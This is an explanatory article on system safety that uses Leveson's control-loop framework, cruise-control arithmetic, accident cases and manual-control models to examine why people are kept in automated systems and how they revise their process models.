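# Why people are kept in automated systems: revising process models when conditions change and errors appear

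## What does a controller need to know about the process it controls?

Automation gives a machine some of the control work that a person used to do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height, software regulates the flows in a chemical plant, and cruise control keeps a car at the speed its driver chose. Almost all such systems still include people, such as the pilots, plant operators and drivers in these examples. In *Safety-III* (2026), Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writes that people stay in systems even where automation is possible because they have advantages over total automation. She stresses that they can change their picture of the system when its designers turn out to have been wrong. Whether that is true depends on what such a picture contains and what happens to control when it is false.

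### The control loop

Engineers draw control as a loop. At the bottom is the process being controlled, in this example a car moving along a road. Above it is the controller, the person or machine that acts to keep the process within set limits. The controller has a goal, say 90 km/h. It acts on the process through actuators (the throttle), and sensors (the speedometer) measure the result. The controller compares this feedback with its goal, and the loop repeats. Outside disturbances, such as hills and headwinds, also affect the process.

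Every step in the loop takes time. The engine takes a moment to respond to the throttle, and the car takes longer to gain speed. A controller that ignores this lag will add more throttle when its last adjustment was already correcting the shortfall in speed.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to find out what state the process is in, and, most important here, be or contain a model of the process. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same conditions to the software that public bodies use to make decisions about households.

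A process model is what a controller assumes about the process: its current state, how it changes, and how it responds to actions. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a great many. In a person, the process model is part of the mental model, which is the person's wider understanding of how something works. In software, it may be only the variables that the program reads before it acts, as Leveson explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) widens the definition to include relevant parts of the environment. A car's controller needs this wider model because the car's motion depends heavily on the road.

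To act, a controller needs a control algorithm as well as a process model. The algorithm is the rule for choosing an action based on the controller's goal and its model, and it may be in code, in a written procedure or in somebody's head. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) drops the word "algorithm" for people and refers to a decision-making process instead, on the grounds that people don't run fixed algorithms. That objection to the word is fair, but a driver who eases off the pedal as the speedometer needle nears the limit is still following some sort of rule, even if she follows a different one tomorrow.

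### Cruise control with the wrong weight

Leveson borrows her example from the engineer John Thomas, who labels the process model "beliefs" in his drawing of the loop. Thomas (2018) applies the drawing to self-driving cars. The designers of a cruise control start with a model of the vehicle (its weight, its engine power, how quickly it responds) and a general idea of roads and traffic. They use these to choose a control algorithm. A simple one sets the throttle in proportion to the speed error, the difference between the speed the driver set and the car's actual speed.

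Everything they took for granted on the way is a design assumption if safety depends on it: a condition that the designers expected to hold once the car was in use. Weight is an obvious one. Caltech's *Cruise control*, a teaching page, sets out the physics as a balance of forces. The engine pushes the car forward. Gravity on a slope, rolling friction and air drag hold it back, and whatever is left over changes its speed:

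mass × acceleration = engine force − slope force − rolling friction − air drag

The figures in this example are rounded but realistic. The designers assume a car of 1,600 kg, with rolling friction equal to 1 per cent of its weight and air drag in newtons equal to half the square of its speed in metres per second. The set speed is 25 m/s (90 km/h). The algorithm sets the engine force at 400 newtons for every metre per second of error. The car settles at the speed where the engine force equals the resistance, so equating the two gives that speed.

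| Total weight | Level road | 5 per cent climb |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 kg, as assumed | 86 km/h | 79 km/h |
| 3,200 kg, with a loaded trailer | 85 km/h | 71 km/h |

A purely proportional rule always settles a little short of the set speed, because zero error would mean zero throttle. The designers know this and accept 79 km/h on a hill. Then an owner hitches up a trailer that weighs as much as the car. On level road almost nothing changes, so a test drive around the block would reveal no problem. On the climb, the car and trailer settle at 71 km/h (slower still with the trailer's air drag, which this calculation omits) while traffic comes up behind at 90 km/h.

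The code contains no bug. At 71 km/h the error is about 5.2 m/s. The program multiplies that by 400, so the engine delivers just under 2,100 newtons, which exactly balances the pull of the hill, the rolling resistance of the tyres and the air drag. The engine could produce more force, but the program doesn't command it because its designers chose the multiplier for a lighter vehicle.

A better algorithm fixes this fault. Caltech's version adds an integral term, which sums the error over time and so keeps adding throttle while any shortfall remains. In its simulation, the car reaches the desired speed within about five seconds even when the mass varies by a factor of three. The improved controller has no more information about the weight than the old one had, but feedback makes up for what the model lacks. A false process model therefore becomes dangerous when feedback fails to expose the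 error, or exposes it too late, or when the algorithm has no useful response to it.

The Mars Polar Lander was lost when its software treated noise from the sensors in its landing legs as a sign of touchdown and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still above the planet. Leveson classes the loss as a system accident, in which the components met their specifications but the way they worked together caused the harm. She argues that in most losses involving software, as in this one, the program does what its developers intended, but they relied on a wrong or incomplete assumption about the process it controls.

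### The designer's model, the real system and the operator's model

With the trailer attached, the car on the hill differed from the car its designers had planned for. Most systems also include an operator, who has their own model of the system.

The designer forms a model of the system before the system exists, so the model is an idealisation based on averages. It may give a valve a single closing time, for example, when the closing times of manufactured valves vary. The system therefore differs from the designer's model as soon as it is built, and it keeps changing as parts wear, maintenance crews replace components and managers alter how the plant runs. Operators form their own model from training and procedures, which are based on the designer's model, and from daily experience of the system. That experience can correct the designer's mistakes that operators inherit through training and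 procedures. It also shows them changes that nobody has written down yet, because manuals are always revised some time after the equipment changes.

This kind of drift can happen without anyone being careless. Makers of implanted pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. Doctors later began implanting the same devices in children, whom the hazard analysis did not cover. The first Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software from the Ariane 4 on a trajectory that the older rocket never took, and broke up shortly after launch. In 1998 controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO, partly because nobody had told the operators about a functional change in one of their procedures. The psychologist Jacques Leplat used the term asynchronous evolution for this pattern, in which one part of a system changes and the parts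 that depend on it do not.

Leveson concludes that, because accidents usually follow some change, planned or not, engineers should write down the assumptions behind a design and watch for signs that they no longer hold. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, extend this concern to assumptions about people. Designers of AI systems also guess how users will behave, and a safety case built on those guesses may fall short in operation.

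Operators are closest to the process but don't necessarily have the most accurate model of it, because they see most processes through instruments that a designer chose. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light showed that the command to close a valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, so an operator who trusted the light had a false model for a good reason. Leveson notes that when an operator departs from procedure, people later say he did his job if his model was better than the designer's, but call it human error if his model was worse, even though he may have reasoned just as well from what he could see.

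### Why a supervisor needs two models

When cruise control takes over the pedal, the driver moves to what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person directs or watches a computer that controls the process. She still needs a model of the car and the road to tell whether the car is going too fast for a bend. She also needs a model of the cruise control, including whether it is on, whether it can brake or only ease the throttle, and how hard it will accelerate if she presses "resume". Without that, she can't tell whether the automation is about to slow the car.

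An error in the second model led to the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had clearance for an approach via a radio beacon named Rozo, which their paper chart identified by the letter R. A pilot typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was steering the aircraft. In the computer's database, R stood for another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and Rozo was listed only under its full name. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. The pilots knew where they wanted to go and how to fly there, but they misunderstood how the computer labelled beacons. As Leveson observes, the computer gave them no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one.

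Investigators found a comparable gap after a May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla Model S with its "Autopilot" engaged hit a truck crossing a highway and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Dobbe quotes, found that the automation could not identify a truck crossing the car's path and was not designed to. It also found that the design let the driver rely too heavily on the automation. To supervise the car safely, a driver had to know that the automation could not handle crossing traffic, and experience driving other cars would not have taught them that.

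Leveson thinks, contrary to a common belief, that people need more training once a computer does the controlling. The supervisor needs both models, and so has to know nearly everything the manual operator knew, plus how the machine behaves. Surveys she cites found that many operators of highly automated systems did not understand how the automation worked. She also wants supervisors to get information directly from the sensors. If all their information comes through the computer, an error in its process model will also mislead the supervisor, who might otherwise have caught it.

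### Changing a number and changing the form

A process model that proves wrong can be repaired in two ways. One is parameter revision, which changes values inside the model but keeps its form. This is enough for the trailer, because the force equation is right again once 3,200 kg replaces 1,600 kg. A driver makes this revision by feel within a minute or so of pulling away, and some machines, known as adaptive controllers, make it from their own measurements.

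Structural revision changes the form of the model by adding a cause, a variable or a failure that the model did not include. Suppose the same car, without its trailer, has slowed to 72 km/h on an icy road, and the driver presses "resume". The speed error is 5 m/s, so the algorithm commands 2,000 newtons. The driven wheels can transmit roughly 7,500 newtons before slipping on dry tarmac, but only about 900 on ice, so they spin. If they are the front wheels, the driver also loses most of her steering.

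The force equation leaves out grip. It treats all the force the engine produces as reaching the road, and no value for the weight will make it describe wheels turning faster than the car is moving. Feedback doesn't solve the problem either. If the speed sensor counts the turns of the driven wheels, its reading climbs towards 90 and the measured error shrinks towards zero while the car is still doing about 72. If the sensor reads true road speed, the integral term that compensated for the trailer now keeps adding throttle to wheels that are already spinning. Someone has to add grip to the model as a limit on force and represent wheel speed separately from the car's speed.

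Once an engineer has done that and given the car a way to estimate grip, the model needs only a new grip value on the next icy road. Whether a surprise requires changing a parameter or the model's structure therefore depends on what the model already contains, so the same patch of ice can require different kinds of revision in different cars.

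## Why are people kept in systems that could run automatically?

Leveson's case for keeping people in automated systems rests on situations in which the designers were wrong about something and a person on the spot can find out. The cruise control on the icy road did not account for grip, and the engineers who had left it out were not in the car. But the driver could feel the wheels spin, guess the reason, lift her foot and use the pedal more gently for the rest of the journey.

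### The argument

Leveson starts from a contrast between human and automated controllers that she credits to Thomas. Reduced to premises and a conclusion, her argument runs like this:

1. Some of the assumptions behind a design will turn out to be wrong in operation.
2. An automated controller has a basically static control algorithm. Its designers build it from a single set of requirements, based on their own model of the process, and it changes only when they update it.
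3. People change their control algorithms, and the process models behind them, in response to feedback and to changes in their goals.
4. So when a design assumption fails, a person may be able to keep the process safe where the automation cannot.

Plenty of evidence shows that design assumptions fail. One F-18 fighter was lost after a mechanical fault made data arrive faster than the software's designers had expected, which overwhelmed the program. Another F-18 got into an attitude its engineers had assumed was impossible, and the software had no instructions for it.

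Leveson gives ordinary driving as an example of people changing their own rules. People who pick up a rental car often try the brakes and steering before they join a motorway. A driver's model of the engine is cruder than an engineer's. It is roughly how hard the car accelerates for each position of the pedal. But she adjusts her rule when the road ices over or the car starts to behave oddly. She also adjusts it when she is late, so the changes people make to their rules don't always improve safety.

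The word "static" is the easiest part of the argument to challenge. A program with fixed rules can't detect that those rules rest on a false assumption. But an adaptive controller already changes some of its own values, and how much further machines can go is an empirical question that a definition can't settle.

Leveson restates the argument in *Safety-III* with more emphasis on performance and less on algorithms. She writes that people are kept in almost all systems because they can adapt what they do to current conditions, and that engineers rely on them to choose the safe action where nobody can specify it for every situation in advance. This claim is broader than the earlier one because it also covers cases where no design assumption was false. For example, a doctor may know that the standard drug is a bad choice for a particular patient, but everyone already knew that some patients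 would be exceptions. A machine with better judgement about individual patients would weaken the broader claim but not the earlier one, because the machine's designers could still be wrong about something.

### What the argument leaves open

The conclusion is only that a person may be able to keep the process safe. An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows that this is not guaranteed.

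In 2014 operators were restarting the plant after a maintenance stop, which involved warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. Everybody believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the catalyst had changed since then and nobody had repeated them. The ethylbenzene did react with the catalyst, producing gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

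Moerdijk fits the premises closely. A design assumption had failed, the automation had been set up for normal running and gave almost no help during a restart, and people were at the controls. They changed what they were doing in response to feedback and made things worse. Leveson explains that the change seemed sensible to them because they shared the designers' belief that a runaway reaction was impossible, they had no training in starting up the plant, and their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was climbing. Managers seem to have counted on them to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the means to recognise it.

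Even a correct model may not help a person prevent an accident. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its automation stopped the pilots from activating the braking system until it was too late to avoid an embankment at the end of the runway. Designers had added the lock to keep the reverse thrusters from deploying in flight, the presumed cause of an earlier accident. The software's criteria for "landed" were not met, partly because the wheels were hydroplaning on the wet runway. The pilots had a better model of the situation than the software did, but they could not act on it in time.

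Leveson therefore attaches three conditions, taken from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, to her claim. People must be able to detect that something is wrong, they must get accurate information about the system's state early enough to prevent a loss, and they must have some action available that will help. All three conditions depend on the design. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and without power they lost their instruments and their means of control.

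Even where the conditions hold, the argument doesn't show that a system is safer with a person in it. Someone who is free to fix a bad rule can also change a good rule into a bad one, so whether the person makes the system safer depends on how often each happens and on what the person's job is. Leveson agrees with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that it is ironic to install automation because it outperforms people and then ask people to watch it.

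The premises also don't specify when the adapting has to happen. They imply that somebody has to revise a program that can't revise itself, and Leveson accepts that engineers can do this through periodic updates. If a factory machine cuts its own power whenever a reading makes no sense, and can stay off without harm, engineers can spend a week working out what went wrong, but an aircraft in flight can't wait that long. The argument is therefore strongest where the process has no safe state to wait in and trouble develops faster than an update could arrive. Leveson expects people to control directly or share control unless engineers have enough confidence in the automation to do without human monitors altogether, though she thinks few safety-critical systems justify that confidence.

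### Why the same ability produces errors

Leveson argues that human ingenuity and error come from the same ability. People solve new problems by forming a guess, acting on it and watching the result, and some guesses are wrong. Rasmussen described human error as an unsuccessful experiment in an unkind environment, meaning one where people can't correct a bad result before it does serious harm. On this view, a designer who removed all such errors would also remove the reason for having a person there.

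Some errors don't come from the problem-solving ability that makes operators valuable. Leveson separates mistakes, in which the intention is wrong, from slips, in which the intention is right but the action is wrong. An operator who means to press button A and presses B has made a slip. Engineers can prevent slips without giving up any adaptability. Aircraft makers fit male and female connectors so that a mechanic can't join the wrong wires, and hospitals could do the same with the tubes that carry food, oxygen and drugs. Mistakes are harder to prevent, because a lock that stops an operator from acting on a wrong intention may also block the right action when the designers' assumptions fail, as happened at Warsaw.

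Rasmussen proposed designing systems to tolerate mistakes by letting people see an error and reverse it before it does unacceptable harm. The "undo" command in a word processor is a familiar example. When a dangerous action cannot be fully reversed, designers can split it into steps so that the operator can check each one, as weapons systems do with arming, aiming and firing.

Learning by experiment is risky because unsafe experiments often end well. Rasmussen argued that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the edge of safe operation and usually discover where it is only by crossing it. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, originally had to enter each treatment's settings twice, once beside the patient and once at the console. After they complained, the makers let them confirm the settings at the console by pressing the return key. Operators soon began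 pressing it the required number of times without looking closely. This adaptation was reasonable as long as the settings were right. The machine treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with the new habit, led to a massive overdose.

### Following a procedure or changing it

A written procedure is a control algorithm that designers give to a person, who has to decide when to stop following it. Dekker, a safety researcher, calls this a double bind in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003). Operators may stick to a procedure when the situation calls for a change, or they may change it and have the change fail. Leveson adds that they can expect blame either way, for being inflexible or for breaking the rules, usually from people who already know the outcome.

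Some simple arithmetic shows why neither "always follow" nor "use your judgement" works as a general instruction. Let *p* be the probability that the procedure doesn't fit the situation, *a* the probability that the operator's change works when the procedure doesn't fit, and *b* the probability that a change causes harm when the procedure would have been fine. Assume that following a procedure that doesn't fit always causes harm, that following one that fits never does, and that all harms are equally bad. Then following the procedure causes harm with probability *p*, while changing it causes harm with probability *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. Changing it is the safer choice when

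*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose a good procedure fails to fit once in a hundred uses, and an operator's changes work half the time when it does. If nothing looks unusual, she should change the procedure only if her changes would do harm less than about once in every 200 times that it was right. If an odd instrument reading raises the chance of a misfit to 30 per cent, changing the procedure is the better choice even if her changes would do harm one time in five when it was right. The figures are invented, but in real cases too, what matters most is how well the operator can tell from the available signs that the procedure has stopped fitting. Dekker contrasts two ideas of what using a procedure involves, rote rule-following and real thinking, and this judgement requires the second.

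Leveson sees the value of procedures. A pilot can't be an expert on every part of the aircraft, and twenty seconds before a crash there's no time to reason from first principles. Training and checklists let her rely on reasoning done in advance. If they don't work, she has to try something else, and the airline depends on her to do it well. Leveson wants organisations to monitor how practice departs from written procedure, learn why the gap is growing, and then change the procedure, the system or both.

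French safety specialists distinguish two kinds of safety. Rule-based safety (*sécurité réglée*) comes from careful design and compliance with safe procedures, while managed safety (*sécurité gérée*) comes from expert staff who can handle the unexpected. FonCSI, a French foundation for research on industrial safety, held a seminar in 2022 on how to combine the two.

### Workers who finish the design

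Much of Leveson's argument goes back to Rasmussen, who in 1987 wrote with his colleague Goodstein of operators *finishing* the design. He reasoned that the gravest threats to a complex system are events nobody anticipated. Designers can't plan a response to such an event, and workers can't recall one from experience because they have never faced the event before. The workers have to invent a response, and this completes work that the designers had to leave unfinished.

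The Canadian engineer Kim Vicente developed this into a design method called cognitive work analysis. *Cognitive Work Analysis Across the System Life Cycle* explains how it differs from two more common approaches. Normative analysis sets out how people should do a job, and descriptive analysis records how they do it now. Vicente's approach, which is formative, identifies how the work and the workers' abilities limit what people could reasonably do, but doesn't prescribe a sequence of actions within those limits.

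On the icy road, a normative analysis would give the driver a script, such as "switch off cruise control, ease off the pedal, don't brake in the bend". A formative analysis would start from the force the tyres can pass to the ice before they slip, about 900 newtons. The designer would then look for a way to show the driver how close she is to that limit, and leave her to decide how to stay within it. In a situation the script's author didn't foresee, such as a trailer pushing the car downhill, the script is useless but the force limit still applies.

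However, a formative analysis can describe only the limits that the analyst knows about. An analyst at Moerdijk who believed that ethylbenzene and the catalyst could not react would have drawn the boundary in the wrong place, and the display would have shown everyone that incorrect boundary.

### Is it a design failure to rely on adaptation?

Rasmussen's successors agree that operators adapt. They disagree about whether a system that needs them to is badly designed.

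One side is resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people and organisations cope with surprise. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods are two of its best-known figures. Hollnagel calls what he considers the prevailing approach Safety-I, which aims to have as few things as possible go wrong and treats people mainly as a hazard. His alternative, Safety-II, aims to have as many things as possible go right and treats people as the source of the flexibility a system needs. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes Safety-II in healthcare as the idea that safety results when people work together to adapt to changing and uncertain conditions. In Leveson's approach, which she calls Safety-III, engineers treat safety as a matter of control and design the whole system, including its people and organisations, to keep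 it out of dangerous states.

The resilience engineers' best argument is that every design is incomplete, for reasons that better engineering can't remove. Hazard analysts also work from a model of the system, and their model can be wrong in the same places as the designer's. For example, Leveson reports that a team of specialists reviewed a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertiliser plant before it went into operation. They used HAZOP, a standard chemical industry method for examining how flows, pressures and other conditions could deviate from what was intended. The review produced 436 actions but missed the need to close one gas supply valve when another part of the plant shut down, and the omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson cites the case to promote STPA, a newer method based on her control-loop approach, but it also shows that a careful review by experienced people can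 leave a serious gap for somebody else to deal with.

Resilience engineers add that investigators get a skewed view of adaptation because they mostly study cases where it failed. Woods argues that pressure to comply with plans and procedures makes a system brittle, so that it copes with the conditions its planners expected but breaks down abruptly in others.

Leveson's best argument is that people can't make up for a bad design by adapting, and that engineers could have foreseen much of what operators end up coping with. In Leveson's example, a hospital installs backup generators because it would be unrealistic to expect staff to improvise without electricity. Good analysis can also find less obvious problems in advance. In an American missile defence system, the software treated a radar track as a live threat until one of three things happened: the radar lost it for long enough, its predicted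 impact time passed, or someone confirmed an interception. Operators could switch off the test for any of these, but the designers hadn't considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three. Old tracks would then stay live indefinitely, and a single mistaken command could enable the launch station to fire with no missile on its way. Analysts using STPA found this on paper, and the fix was to change the software. Relying on an alert operator to catch the problem would have been a design failure.

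She also doubts that frontline staff know enough to adapt safely by themselves. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, and that is nearly always safe because there is little traffic nearby. At a busy city airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The decision to abort was right for each pilot's own aircraft. Only someone who could see the whole airport could have known about the danger from the crossing runway, and removing that danger takes different procedures or a different runway layout.

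Leveson's objection to learning from success draws on a case at a hospital. A nurse had never given a certain drug before a particular kind of operation, and no patient had come to harm. Then the hospital introduced a new operation that required the drug, but nobody told the nurse. The usual handover between doctor and nurse didn't cover the drug, and everyone assumed that someone else had given it. The nurse had learned from earlier, successful operations to leave it out. The omission happened three times before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods.

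Leveson argues that Safety-I is a caricature that bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She says engineers have always kept people for their flexibility. She has a point that prevention was never purely a matter of waiting for accidents. But her own account of traditional process safety partly supports Hollnagel's description of attitudes to people. She writes that companies try to prevent human error by giving operators detailed procedures "with an emphasis on compliance".

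Hollnagel doesn't want to discard the older methods and has called for combining the two ways of thinking. The remaining dispute is mostly a factual one about how well engineers can predict what a complex system will do. Leveson has written that because people design engineered systems, and so know the design, they can usually predict how the parts will behave together. Resilience engineers think people often can't, especially when the system includes people with conflicting goals and too little time.

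Leveson's own first premise is that some design assumptions will be wrong even after good analysis. If so, some reliance on adaptation is unavoidable, and it makes little sense to call all of it a design failure. She comes close to conceding this when she writes that the resilience of any system will always be limited, and that designing for the unforeseen may not be possible in every case. She can fairly call it a failure to leave operators to deal with a hazard that someone could have found, or to leave them without information and controls for the hazards that nobody could have found. Both failures occurred at Moerdijk. Repeating the old catalyst test might have exposed the reaction before the restart, and a display of how fast the temperature was rising might have warned the operators during it.

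### Other reasons for keeping people

Plenty of people have jobs in automated systems for reasons unrelated to adaptability, and it's easy to mistake those reasons for a safety case.

Cost usually works against keeping people. Leveson says that the push to remove pilots from cockpits arises because pilots are expensive and scarce, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration is resisting single-pilot airliners on safety grounds. But cost can also keep people in a system, because some tasks are expensive or awkward to automate. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which Leveson considers a common mistake, since nobody has planned the remaining tasks as a job. An employer who keeps an operator only because a machine would cost more will let the operator go when machines get cheaper. If the operator had also been quietly correcting for the designers' wrong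 assumptions, the system loses those corrections too, and perhaps nobody notices until something unexpected happens.

Public acceptance is a separate reason to keep people in automated systems. If passengers refuse to board an airliner with an empty cockpit, the airline has a reason to employ a pilot regardless of accident rates. A pilot who couldn't help in an emergency would reassure passengers just as well, as long as they didn't know that.

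People are also kept in automated systems so that someone is accountable. Patients may want a doctor to make the final decision about their treatment because a doctor can explain it and answer for it, and that is a respectable reason even if software would choose equally well. A less respectable reason is to have someone to blame. Leveson observes that operators have been convenient scapegoats after accidents, drawing attention away from mistakes in design and management. An operator doesn't need good instruments or a working override to take the blame, so an organisation that keeps people for this purpose has little reason to pay for either.

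The law can also require a person, and lawmakers can change that requirement even if people's abilities stay the same. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats this requirement as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical and national rules.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to spot anomalies and unexpected performance, guard against relying too much on the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements are close to Rasmussen's three conditions, but Article 14 has wider aims, protecting fundamental rights as well as health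 and safety. For example, a recruiter who overrides a system's unfair rejection of an applicant is doing what Article 14 intends, even if no design assumption has failed.

Article 14 does not apply yet because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and the running of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft and cars, the source of many of Leveson's examples, because the EU approves them under separate legislation.

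## How do people revise a process model and a way of controlling?

Leveson's argument depends on people changing their process models and control algorithms in response to feedback. Engineers have measured closely how people do this when steering something by hand, but they know far less about how people work out what has gone wrong in a chemical plant or a cockpit.

### From a mismatch to a new rule

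Suppose a driver on a motorway notices her car drifting to the left. She expected it to run straight, so the feedback doesn't match her process model. She steers a little to the right before she knows the cause. Then she thinks of two explanations, a crosswind and a soft front tyre, and looks for a way to tell them apart. When the road enters a cutting that blocks the wind, she relaxes the steering for a moment, and the car still drifts. She concludes that the tyre is soft, so the car may pull harder to the left when she brakes. Until the next exit she drives more slowly, leaves a longer gap and brakes gently.

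The driver noticed a mismatch, formed a hypothesis, tested it with an action, read the feedback, updated her process model and changed her control algorithm. People don't always take these steps in order. She corrected her steering before she had a hypothesis, and people often have to act first because the process keeps changing while they think.

A test helps only if the competing hypotheses predict different results. The extra heat at Moerdijk would warm the reactor whether the operators had guessed right or a runaway reaction had begun, so they couldn't tell from a rising temperature that they were wrong.

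### How a pilot makes up for the aircraft

Manual tracking is the best-measured case. In its simplest form, a person watches a dot on a screen and uses a stick to hold it on a line while a random-looking signal keeps pushing it away. The screen shows only the error, which is the distance between the dot and the line. Engineers call this a compensatory task, and it resembles holding an aircraft's nose level in gusty air.

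Pilots change their methods to suit each new machine, in a way that keeps the combined behaviour of pilot and machine nearly constant. This regularity makes it possible to model pilots mathematically. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes an early report to the Aeronautical Research Committee which held that a mathematical treatment was almost impossible because pilots would adapt to each machine.

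McRuer and Krendel show this with recordings of a professional instructor pilot controlling several simulated processes. In engineering notation, dividing by *s* means adding up the input over time, and *K*, the process gain, sets how strongly the process responds to the stick.

| Process | What the stick sets | What the pilot's stick movements followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K*/*s* | Speed | The error | 0.14 s |
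| *K*/(*s*(*s* + 3)) | Speed, which takes a moment to build up | A mix of the error and its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| *K*/*s*² | Acceleration | The rate of change of the error | 0.43 s |

When the stick set the position directly, a different and less practised person moved it in proportion to the error added up over time. In every case the operator supplied whatever the process lacked. Multiplying the operator's response by the process therefore gives roughly the same result each time, which McRuer and Krendel call the crossover model:

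operator × process ≈ (ω_c / *s*) · e^(−τ*s*)

After a delay of τ seconds, the controlled object moves back towards its target at a speed equal to the error times ω_c, which engineers call the crossover frequency. If ω_c is 4 radians per second and τ is 0.2 seconds, an error of 1 degree produces a correction of 4 degrees per second a fifth of a second later. Feedback corrects disturbances much slower than the crossover frequency but does little about much faster ones.

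### When the gain doubles

Because corrections arrive late, a controller who reacts too strongly can push the process past its target, correct too late in the other direction and start a growing oscillation. The phase margin is a measure of how much more lateness the loop could stand before that happened. In the crossover model, it is

phase margin = π/2 − τω_c radians

With ω_c = 4 and τ = 0.2, the phase margin is 1.571 − 0.8 = 0.771 radians, or about 44 degrees. The pilot could take nearly 0.2 seconds longer to react before the loop became unstable.

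Suppose the process is *K*/*s* and a fault doubles its gain, so that each stick movement has twice the effect. If the pilot carries on as before, ω_c rises to 8 and the margin falls to 1.571 − 1.6 = −0.029 radians, or about −2 degrees, which makes the loop slightly unstable. Solving the closed-loop equation gives an oscillation with a period of about 0.8 seconds that doubles in size roughly every ten seconds. If the gain had tripled, the oscillation would double about every half second. When the gain has only doubled, the pilot can restore the 44-degree margin with a parameter revision, moving the stick half as far for the same error.

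A pilot could guard against such faults by always using a low gain, but would then track less accurately. McRuer and Krendel derive an approximation, the "1/3 law", in which the average squared error divided by the average squared target signal is about a third of (ω_i/ω_c)², where ω_i is the highest frequency in the target signal. If ω_i is 1 radian per second, the typical error is about 14 per cent of the signal when ω_c is 4, and about 29 per cent when ω_c is 2.

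Lowering the gain isn't enough if the form of the process changes. Suppose a stick that used to set speed now sets acceleration, so the process changes from *K*/*s* to *K*/*s*². A pilot who still moves the stick in proportion to the error has a phase margin of −τω_c, which is negative at any gain. Moving the stick less only slows the growth of the oscillation. The pilot has to change the form of the control algorithm by also responding to how fast the error is changing.

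Doing so takes effort and slows the pilot down, as the 0.43-second delay in the table shows. In more extensive measurements, McRuer and Krendel give typical values of 4.75 radians per second and 0.18 seconds for *K*/*s*, close to those in the worked example, but 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds for *K*/*s*². By the formula above, the margin drops from about 41 degrees to about 29. They also list a reduced ability to cope with the unexpected as a drawback of adapting. A pilot already working hard to make up for an awkward aircraft is therefore less able to respond when something else changes.

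### What the crossover model leaves out

The crossover model describes how people control a process once they have adapted to it, but not how they adapt or how long that takes. Its numbers come from operators who were highly motivated, well trained and fully attentive, and whose process stayed the same throughout each measurement.

The crossover model is also only an approximation. People add small random movements, and the equation fits poorly at frequencies far from crossover. It applies best when the person sees only the error, but a driver who can see the bend ahead has more information. In *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) call the model severely limited as a description of realistic control tasks. On a pursuit display, the person sees the target and the controlled object separately, and so can learn to anticipate the target.

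### How long people take to notice a change

Researchers study how people adapt by changing the process in the middle of a run. *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022) traces the usual description of what follows to work by Laurence Young and colleagues in 1964. In this description, the person detects that the process has changed, identifies the new process and adjusts their control to suit it. A later model by Anil Phatak adds a stage before detection, in which the person still applies the old rule to the new process.

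Van Ham and colleagues measured how long people took to detect a change in the system they were controlling. Six master's students with experience of tracking tasks used a side stick to hold the pitch of a simulated aircraft on target. In each 95-second run, at a moment they couldn't predict, the stick changed from roughly setting the pitch's speed to roughly setting its acceleration. They were told to track as accurately as possible and to press a button when they noticed a change. Over 96 runs, the median time from change to button press was 6.6 seconds. The students pressed too early three times and missed one change.

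The crossover model helps explain why they could take so long without losing control. Suppose the operator from the worked example, with ω_c at 4 and τ at 0.2 seconds, had fully adapted to the first of van Ham and colleagues' two processes. If this operator kept the old rule after the change, the phase margin would drop to about −4 degrees, and the swings would double in size roughly every six seconds. A more severe change would be noticeable sooner but leave less time to respond.

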